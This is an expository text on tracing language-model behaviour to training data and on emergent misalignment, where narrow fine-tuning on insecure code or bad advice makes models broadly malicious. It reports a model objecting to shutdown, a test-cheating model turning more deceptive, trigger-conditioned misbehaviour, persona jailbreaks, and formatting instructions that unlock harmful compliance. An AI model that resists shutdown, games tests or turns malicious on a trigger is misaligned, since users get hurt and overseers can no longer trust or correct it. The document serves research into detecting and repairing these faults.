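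Statisticians introduced influence functions in the 1970s. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Let *θ* be the model's parameters and *L*(*z*, *θ*) its loss on a document *z*, which is low when the model gives high probability to the document's words. Let *J*(*θ*) be the average loss over all *N* training documents. In the ideal case, training finds the parameters *θ*\* at which *J* is lowest. Now give one document *z* a small extra weight *ε*, so that training minimizes *J*(*θ*) + *εL*(*z*, *θ*) instead. At the new minimum the slope is zero in every direction:

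∇*J*(*θ*) + *ε*∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) = 0.

Here ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. Raising *ε* slightly from zero adds a little of ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*) to the left side, so the parameters have to move until ∇*J* has changed by the opposite amount. How far they move depends on the curvature matrix *H*, also known as the Hessian, which records how each slope of *J* changes as each parameter changes. This gives *H*(d*θ*/d*ε*) = −∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*), or

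d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*).

If *f*(*θ*) is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, the chain rule turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the output:

d*f*/d*ε* = −∇*f*(*θ*\*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*).

The last factor is the document's pull on the parameters. The inverse curvature matrix weakens that pull in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrains the parameters, and the first factor measures how much the output responds to the resulting parameter change. Multiplying the result by 1/*N* estimates the effect of adding a second copy of the document, and multiplying it by −1/*N* estimates the effect of removing it.

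For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, predicts *y* as *θx*, and trains on the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3), (1, 4) and (3, 9). With the loss ½(*θx* − *y*)², the best *θ* is 3, so the model predicts 18 for *x* = 6. We can estimate how removing the pair (1, 4) would change that prediction. The gradient of the pair's loss is *x*(*θx* − *y*) = −1, *H* is the average of *x*², which is 12/4 = 3, and the gradient of the prediction 6*θ* is 6. The influence is −6 × ⅓ × (−1) = 2, and multiplying by −¼ gives an estimated change of −0.5. Retraining on the other three pairs gives *θ* = 32/11 and a prediction of 17.45, a change of −0.55.

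If the fourth pair had been (10, 30), *H* would have been 25.75 and the same removal would have changed the prediction by only about 0.06. That pair fits *θ* = 3 exactly and outweighs the others.

### Approximations and checks

For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have 49 billion billion entries. The assumptions behind the derivation also fail for language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and many parameter settings may fit the data equally well, in which case *H* has no inverse.

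Grosse and colleagues replace *H* with a simpler matrix with no negative curvature, and add a small positive number to its diagonal so that it always has an inverse. These changes slightly alter what the formula estimates, which is now how the model would adjust to a document while staying close to its present parameters and outputs. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect it to miss cases in which training reorganizes the model's internal representations.

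To make the matrix small enough to compute, the researchers treat the layers as independent and write each layer's part as a product of two small matrices, one calculated from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of a million entries each replace one with a trillion. They then correct the scale along each of the product's main directions. The full method is called EK-FAC, and they apply it only to the feed-forward layers, leaving out the attention heads.

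Researchers still have to compute a gradient for every document they want to rank. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining the model, so they rank a sample and handle dozens of questions in one pass.

One way to check the rankings is to remove the top-ranked examples and retrain the model. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions. After they removed 2,000 training examples at random, the model answered 57% of test questions correctly, on average over five training runs. When they removed the 2,000 that EK-FAC ranked highest for those test questions, it answered 38% correctly. A ranking that compares gradients and ignores curvature takes less compute and was nearly as effective,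 with accuracy at 43% after its top examples were removed.

So the method does find examples that matter, at least in fine-tuning. Ruis and colleagues didn't attempt the same check on pretraining data, which would take far more computation. Li, Zhao and colleagues are more sceptical. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), they found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They blame approximation errors and incomplete training. They also fault the definition of influence, because a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour.

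### Facts and methods

Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to investigate whether language models solve maths problems by looking up stored answers or by applying a method. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They drew 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens, and ranked them by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. A typical factual question asked for the tallest mountain in the world and its height. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple linear equations, and the models worked through them step by step.

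For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%) in 55% of cases with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, this happened twice with the smaller model, both times with the steps scattered over separate documents, and never with the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find documents in the sample containing results of individual steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but these documents ranked below the top 500.

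The documents that ranked highly for reasoning questions often demonstrated the method. Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different. This correlation was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that were worded like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. However, the format of the worked steps seems to explain part of the correlation.

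In an earlier result consistent with this, Grosse and colleagues traced an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential documents shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its subject. For a model with 52 billion, the most influential document was a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. They also found that a document has almost no influence if its key phrases appear in the reverse of their order in the question and answer, so even the larger models generalized less flexibly than this example suggests.

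These results suggest why broad data might produce general skills. A page that demonstrates the slope formula is useful for any pair of points, so developers need to include varied demonstrations of methods in the training data, not every possible calculation. But a model can't derive a fact such as the year a particular library opened from the opening dates of other libraries. This may partly explain why removing biology papers left such a lasting gap in O'Brien and colleagues' models.

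Ruis and colleagues did not vary the breadth of the data, so their study can't show that broader data would have made either model better at reasoning. Someone could test that by training two models on equal amounts of text, one with many kinds of worked method and one with few. The study also covers only three simple kinds of maths and excludes fine-tuning data.

The researchers ranked only a sample of the training documents, and the ones that matter most for reasoning could be too rare to have appeared in it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the top documents were clearly relevant and a model hardly needs rare documents to subtract small numbers. Their argument seems right for arithmetic but less convincing for harder problems.

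Each document usually contributed less to a reasoning answer than to a factual one, relative to the amount of information in the answer. But the results don't show that reasoning draws evenly on a huge number of documents. With the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a greater share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. If influence were spread more evenly for reasoning, that share would be smaller. The researchers say this difference may be noise. For the question where influence was most concentrated, the top document was irrelevant to it.

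Factual answers can also be hard to trace to particular documents. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on either the full text of Wikipedia or a filtered version. The filter removed sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and sentences that mention only one half if that name was fairly rare. The model trained on the full text learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested, and the model trained on the filtered text failed to learn only 261 of these. It may have got some of the rest through lucky guesses, since the test offers a fixed list of answers, or from sentences the filter missed. But the models probably also picked up facts from indirect evidence.

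Sindlinger and colleagues then used influence functions on the facts that only the full model had learned. Of the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 19% on average mentioned both halves of the fact and 66% mentioned only one. Very short sentences such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." often ranked highly, which they attribute to how they normalized the scores. Results were better for grammatical patterns, with up to 86% of the top sentences for one pattern containing it. The models were much smaller than Cohere's, so the proportions may not be the same for Cohere's models. Still, a developer who opens the top-ranked documents for a false statement should expect many of them not to contain it.

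### Matching text

Searching the training data for the model's exact words is much faster than calculating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer of 450 tokens.

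The speed comes from sorting the text in advance. If a corpus consists of the sentence "the cow eats the grass", its suffixes, the pieces that run from each word to the end, are, in alphabetical order, "cow eats the grass", "eats the grass", "grass", "the cow eats the grass" and "the grass". Every occurrence of a phrase starts a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to one another. The last two, for example, both start with "the". A search can halve the sorted list at each step, so it needs only about 42 comparisons to find where a phrase belongs among 4.6 trillion entries.

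For each position in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of words that also appears in the training data. It drops runs that are contained in longer ones, keeps the longest and most unusual of the rest, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. A user who reads that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can open the matching pages and judge whether they are reliable.

A match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. If the sentence about the Space Needle appears on hundreds of pages, the model might have produced it even if any one of them had been missing from its training data. Matching also misses documents that influenced the answer but share no wording with it. For example, a page of code that helped a model learn to calculate slopes may share no phrases with its answer about a particular line.

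Small changes can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace does much worse than a rival method on code passages longer than 15 tokens when the variables have been renamed, because each new name interrupts the match.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to a model's moral judgements. Of the words that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% were in the decision. Decisions are short, which accounts for some of the difference, but the tool gave almost no information about the decision, which is the part of the response a developer would most want to explain.

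### Removing the examples behind a fault

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) gives the most complete example of a repair. It examines OLMo 2 7B after DPO, a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. The model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It did so in 7.63% of responses to 120 such prompts, but almost never before DPO.

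The researchers compared activations instead of gradients. For each of the 378,341 pairs in the DPO data, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one to find the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They found the direction of the fault in the same way, using 150 prompts that trigger it, and ranked the pairs by how closely the two directions agreed. Many of the top pairs were mislabeled, because the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Developers had collected the answers from 20 language models and had another model grade them, and this process evidently rewarded some of the harmful ones.

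Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top-ranked pairs and repeated the DPO training. For comparison, they also retrained the model after removing random pairs, pairs that a gradient-based method ranked highly, or pairs whose accepted answer a language model rated as more toxic than the rejected one. The table shows how often each retrained model complied with the harmful requests.

| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
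|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Activations | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |

Removing 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data, chosen by their activations reduced the fault by 63%, with no loss on tests of maths and instruction-following. This is good evidence that the attribution found real causes, but weaker evidence that it beats a simple filter. Filtering by toxicity ratings reduced the fault by 54% with only 3,000 pairs removed, fewer than 1% of the data, and at that size it did better than either kind of attribution. At 30,000 pairs, the activation method was ahead by 0.75 percentage points. Removing random pairs gave results that differed by as much as 1.5 points, so the 0.75-point lead could be due to chance variation between training runs, which the reported margins of error don't cover.

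Attribution had a clearer advantage in finding the fault than in repairing it. Xiao and Aranguri discovered this previously unknown fault by taking random samples of user prompts and training pairs, grouping those whose directions agreed, and reading the groups. A toxicity filter can't reveal that formatting instructions trigger the problem, although filtering the data from the start might have prevented it.

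They tried two other repairs. The first swapped the labels of the top 30,000 pairs, so that the refusal became the preferred answer. This cut the fault to 1.66%, but the model's score on a maths test fell from 72.5% to 68.2%. Swapping random pairs lowered the maths score about as much. The second repair used the record of which language model wrote each answer. Removing all data from the four models most common among the suspicious pairs cut the fault to between 1.17% and 3.28%, depending on how they ranked the pairs, with little or no loss in maths.

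When every training example is harmful, removing some of them helps less. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a newer OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to a varied set of test questions were then harmful. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples reduced this to about 40%, while removing a random 20%, or the 20% that a standard harmfulness filter rated worst, barely changed it. Attribution did pick out something that the filter missed, since removing the *least* influential 20% raised the rate to almost 55%. But a reduction of 5 points is small. Training on a random 5% of the examples was enough to produce the whole problem, so the many examples left after a removal can easily sustain it.

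The filter did as well as attribution when Paulo and colleagues mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. A developer who can describe what is wrong with the bad examples should therefore probably try a simple filter first. Attribution is more useful when the examples all look alike, or when nobody knows what they have in common.

A direction in the model's activations can itself be used to filter training data with little compute. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on a public dataset of human-written conversations, of which 2–3% were toxic. Training on all the data raised the model's score on a conversation test from 38 to 67, but also raised a rating of how "evil" its answers were from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. They then scored each conversation by how far its activations extended along a direction for evil, and trained on only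 the 5% with the lowest scores. That model also reached 67, with an evil rating of 0.8. On this dataset, the simple score did better overall than influence functions. It was less reliable when the harmful examples were unlike the test questions, and on a dataset of mistaken maths solutions it sometimes failed entirely to find them.

Removing a few examples works best when the fault is a specific fact. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark, planted false statements in a model's training data, such as that an Italian cheese came from Canada. When researchers removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject and retrained the model, it repeated the falsehoods less often than when they removed examples chosen by simpler methods. Planted falsehoods are an easy target, though, because the researchers controlled where they appeared.

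### Many causes, high costs and closed data

Removing one document may not change a model's answer, even when the answer depends on the group that document belongs to. If 100 pages state the same fact, each can have an influence close to zero, though the model wouldn't learn the fact if all of them were removed. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing one document at a time, and adding up those estimates doesn't reliably give the effect of removing the group. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a related problem, that one example's effect is spread so thinly over a large model's parameters that noise can hide it. The most influential examples also differ between models, so Paulo and colleagues got the best results when they used a ranking on the model that had produced it.

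Time and money limit how much data developers can search. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with influence functions, not counting the curvature matrix, and 57 seconds with the activation-based filter. At those rates, 5 million documents would take 67 days with influence functions and a little over 3 days with the filter. Xiao and Aranguri put the price of ranking their 378,341 pairs at $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with toxicity ratings, before any retraining. A position paper, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), argues that attribution methods should have to beat their rivals on the same budget, and that they can add an explanation of why certain data mattered. The studies of repair support that view, since simple filters were often competitive at removing bad examples but couldn't explain an unexpected fault.

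Tracing an answer to its training documents requires access to the training data, which most companies keep private. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive open model whose developers had released both the post-training data and the intermediate versions needed to repeat the training. Ruis and colleagues could study Cohere's models because several of the researchers worked at the company. When ChatGPT began mentioning goblins, OpenAI was able to search the model's fine-tuning data, which outside researchers could not have done.

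## Narrow fine-tuning that made a model misbehave broadly

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad career advice, and it gave harmful answers to a varied set of questions. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give harmful or malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the original experiment in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

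Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security vulnerability, with no comment or warning. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. But its answers also included praise for Nazi ideology, recommendations to commit crimes and claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another language model judge the answers. About 20% were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

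The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions and the model. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it was 6% on a wider set of 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. Weaker models hardly showed the effect, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about half the time.

Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of comparison model. One was trained on secure code and another on examples of complying with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but the requests explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. None became broadly misaligned in the same way. Because the third kind was trained on identical code, the researchers concluded that the apparent intent behind an answer matters, not just its content.

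Later results weaken that conclusion. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) retested GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions came with a similar note about preparing a class. In GPT-4o the rate was 0.3%. When Nadaf trained a smaller open model, the teaching version produced at least as much misalignment (4.5% to 8.0%) as the ordinary one (1.8% to 5.2%).

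The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, from health to car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers to the questions in any one subject made it broadly misaligned, and training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong ones.

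### How generalization carried the harm

Like the CoinRun levels, the insecure-code examples fit more than one rule, including "write insecure code" and "answer as a malicious character would". A model trained only on those 6,000 examples could hardly learn the second rule, because nothing in them shows how a malicious character talks about husbands or dinner parties. But GPT-4o had already trained on a huge range of fiction, satire and argument. If that training gave it a general feature for malicious characters, a small amount of narrow data could strengthen the feature, which would affect the model's answers on every subject where the feature matters.

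This complicates the case for broad data. The first step of the argument holds, since broad pretraining produced a feature that affects the model's behavior far beyond the fine-tuning examples. But a general feature can represent something harmful as easily as something useful, and a harmful one then does harm in many situations.

Fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only on the training subject. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, did this by adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs. Without the penalty, training favoured a broadly misaligned version, which achieved lower loss, withstood small disturbances better and had more influence on how the model predicted ordinary pretraining text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for alternatives using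 different learning schedules, but found no strong run that fit the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned on other subjects.

Several results suggest that the general feature exists before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained to behave as an assistant. Wang and colleagues produced it with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. A score carries far less information than a written example, so most of the detail of the misbehaviour must come from the model itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers to that question would be afterwards.

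### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

To find out which feature the fine-tuning had strengthened, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a direction, like the grass direction in the cow example, but nobody labels the examples or chooses the directions in advance. For each activation, the autoencoder works as follows:

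1. It calculates a score for every entry in the dictionary.
2. It keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. It multiplies each remaining direction by its score and adds the results to rebuild the activation.
4. During training, it compares the rebuilt activation with the original and adjusts its directions and scoring rule to reduce the squared error.

If *x* is the activation, *b* a constant offset, *dᵢ* the directions and *zᵢ* the scores, the rebuilt version is

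*x̂* = *b* + Σ *zᵢdᵢ*, with at most *k* of the *zᵢ* different from zero,

and training minimizes |*x* − *x̂*|².

Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 6), the offset is zero and the dictionary has four directions: A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0), C = (0, 0, 1) and D = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the score is the overlap with each direction, A gets 3, B gets 4, C gets 6 and D gets 5. With *k* = 2, the autoencoder keeps C and D and rebuilds the activation exactly, as 6 × C + 5 × D = (3, 4, 6). Without D, it would keep B and C, which give (0, 4, 6), a squared error of 9.

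Limiting the number of active features makes the dictionary informative. Without the limit, A, B and C could rebuild any activation perfectly, whatever the activations had in common. The limit causes errors, which training can reduce by finding directions, such as D, for combinations that often occur together.

The OpenAI autoencoder had 2.1 million directions and used 64 of them, about 0.003%, for each token. Wang and colleagues trained it on activations from the middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They expected the features that matter for generalization to form in pretraining.

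### The toxic persona feature

The researchers ran GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers. They averaged each feature's activation over the text and calculated how much that average changed after fine-tuning. They ranked the features by increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.

They then added each of the 1,000 directions to the original model's activations to test whether the features affected its answers, which an increase alone doesn't show. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they adjusted the strength to keep incoherent answers at 10% or below. They ended up with ten features that made the original model misaligned when added and reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

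Feature 10 had the strongest effect. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Across the models trained on good and bad advice or code, the change in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others.

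Feature 10 also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests, so the feature could serve as an early warning. A developer without a suitable test might also have found the feature from the fine-tuning examples alone. When Wang and colleagues compared activations on those examples, feature 10 ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features ranked between 45th and 73rd. A person could read the top 100 features, but would still need a behavioural test to know which ones mattered.

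Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, another model could detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief. Ordinary post-training is longer and broader, and it may change so many features that the important ones are hard to identify.

### What steering and labels establish

Adding feature 10 to the original model shows that strengthening the feature is enough to cause misaligned answers. Subtracting it from a fine-tuned model gives weaker evidence about why that model misbehaves, because the subtraction could offset a change that happened elsewhere in the model. Suppose the tendency to give a harmful answer is *p* + *q*, and fine-tuning raises *q* from 0 to 2 while *p* stays at 1. Subtracting 2 from *p* brings the total back to 1, even though *p* didn't cause the increase. The rise in feature 10 makes such an offset less likely here,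 but doesn't rule it out.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether strengthening the toxic persona feature lowers the loss on the training data. They added the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o, changed nothing else, and measured the loss on each dataset. The loss fell on all the bad-advice datasets and rose on almost all the good-advice ones. Training on bad advice can therefore lower the loss by strengthening this feature, which supports their explanation more directly than steering the fine-tuned model does.

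A search through 1,000 directions might find a few that cause misaligned answers by chance. For *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models and, for three of them, added a comparison with features drawn at random from the 200 that had increased most. At its best strength, the average random feature produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen by their descriptions. The strongest feature, in the fourth model, reached 62%, well above the 35% that fine-tuning produced. So the persona result is not unique to GPT-4o or to OpenAI's autoencoder.

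Nadaf tested whether the internal structure is necessary for misbehaviour to spread. He gave an open model identical answers after describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded the difference in activations. The differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated topics. When he removed the shared directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. The intervention may have prevented broad misbehaviour only because it prevented the narrow kind, so it doesn't isolate what makes the behaviour spread. Nadaf also took the directions from a model that had already been post-trained, so they may not come from pretraining.

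The label "toxic persona" is a person's summary of the texts that activate feature 10. Wang and colleagues tested the label on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's restrictions. Some jailbreaks describe an unrestricted character for the model to play. The feature was more active on one of these than on a harmless prompt 96% of the time, and than on another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time. This is good evidence that the label describes what the feature detects.

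A feature's description is weak evidence of what the feature does. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 features per model, mostly because their descriptions mentioned things like deception or jailbreaks, and only 20% of these caused misalignment when strengthened. How much a feature increased after fine-tuning didn't predict its effect either. In the OpenAI study, the ten features most effective at causing misalignment include two with the harmless labels "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative". Strengthening the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend illegal acts but didn't make it state more falsehoods, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature did. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

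A label also doesn't identify the training data that would strengthen the feature. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination near the top. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. Wang and colleagues similarly found that flawed code and maths solutions written by people barely activated feature 10. Some models fine-tuned on those solutions gave misaligned answers, but mostly once they had also become incoherent. Vetter and colleagues note that a language model generated every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment, so it is unclear how often ordinary human errors would cause it.

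*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that explanations of this kind rely on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It instead examines how similar the base model's representations of the fine-tuning data and the test questions are. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report a related finding, that fine-tuning shifts activations in similar directions for training and test prompts. This account and the persona account could both be true, because a shared feature for bad characters is one way for the two kinds of text to be similar. They would be rivals if similarity predicted the spread of misbehavior equally well when no persona feature changed.

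### Mixing harmful and harmless data

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers. Mild misalignment appeared with 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code. In both domains, the toxic persona feature rose noticeably with as little as 5% bad answers, when the misalignment score was still 0%. A developer who looked only at the scores might conclude that a small share of bad data is tolerable.

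Dubiński and colleagues found that this can be falsely reassuring. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the eight questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a string of Python code. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Plain questions | With the formatting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
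| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

When 10% of the mixture was ordinary conversation, the misalignment almost disappeared on the plain test but remained when the question resembled the harmful part of the training data. Even a mixture with 5% insecure code left some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

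A topic can also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

This resembles the robot data in which the camera's position identified the task. The poison appeared only with fish, and the insecure code only in programming tasks, so a model can fit both parts of the mixture by behaving badly in one context and well in the other. Adding more harmless conversations is consistent with that rule, but harmless examples in the same context as the harmful ones would contradict it, so they should help more. Wang and colleagues' mixtures did include secure and insecure code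 in the same context, but their scores come from ordinary questions, which might have missed bad behavior that appears only in certain contexts.

Harmless training data may not be necessary for a trigger to confine the misbehavior. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an open model trained only on bad medical advice marked with a trigger gave no misaligned answers without the trigger and 22.8% with it. When half of the data was harmless, the rates were 0.5% and 19.2%. Models don't always keep the effects of harmful and harmless data so separate. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated conversations to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment slightly at best, and the subject of the advice mattered far more.

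Nadaf got more broad misalignment when he spread a fixed amount of bad advice over four subjects instead of one. The increase was larger than he got from merging separately trained models or from an equally varied mixture of harmless data. This fits the idea of two competing rules, since bad advice on four subjects makes a model less likely to learn "be wrong about medicine" and more likely to learn "be wrong about everything". The result comes from a single open model with 14 billion parameters.

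So broader fine-tuning data don't reliably prevent emergent misalignment. A developer should at least test a fine-tuned model with prompts that resemble each part of its training data, because a model can do well on general questions and still misbehave on prompts that resemble one part.

### Repair with a few good examples

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. (The paper gives the number of examples as both 120 and 200, but 35 steps of four would be 140.) Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps, so good examples seem to generalize as readily as bad ones.

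These scores make the repair look more complete than it was. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona feature stayed above its original level. Training on another subject seems to suppress the broader misbehaviour without removing what the model learned from the bad examples.

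To repair the same kind of model, Dubiński and colleagues trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Its answers to plain questions were then almost all harmless. With the formatting instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for plain questions. That rate is small, but the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about quick repairs. Rao and colleagues trained an open model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair it, and further risky advice no longer had much effect. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. They tested only one model,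 and OpenAI's repair used other data, so this doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result. But it shows that a study of repair needs good and bad examples that differ only in quality.

Developers can also try to prevent the problem through inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts to make the bad answer look like ordinary obedience. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, each with an instruction to get trivia wrong and be truthful about everything else. When that instruction appeared with the eight unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers. In a similar experiment with insecure code, even a harmless instruction to seek the truth could set off the misbehaviour.

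Correcting the features directly gave uneven results too. Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment to about 1% in one model by subtracting a single feature, but in two of their four models, subtracting the feature that caused the most misalignment when added didn't reliably reduce it. Nadaf tried three ways of editing a fine-tuned model's weights, and none removed the tendency to misbehave. The 4chan experiment suggests that pretraining on toxic text may make such features easier to steer, but none of these studies tested whether it also makes emergent misalignment easier to repair.

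## Clinical triage: errors that were located but not corrected

Researchers caused emergent misalignment on purpose, but most faults in working systems are unplanned. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct one such fault, a language model's failure to recognize patients who need urgent attention. A probe distinguished dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the best of four methods for changing the model's answers corrected fewer than a quarter of its misses.

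The researchers conclude that current interpretability methods don't reliably lead to the correction of errors. This is evidence against the last link of the chain, from knowing the cause of an error to correcting it. The strength of that evidence depends on whether they had found the cause.

### The cases and the models

Triage means sorting patients by urgency. A physician on the research team wrote 200 short cases, of which 132 described a hazard and 68 were harmless. Another 200 cases were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 described a hazard. Three physicians labelled all 400 cases and settled disagreements by consensus. The physician-written hazards include emergencies such as anaphylaxis and suicide risk, but also 16 cases about patients not taking their prescriptions and 21 about privacy.

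The models answered in free text. A program counted an answer as a detection if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

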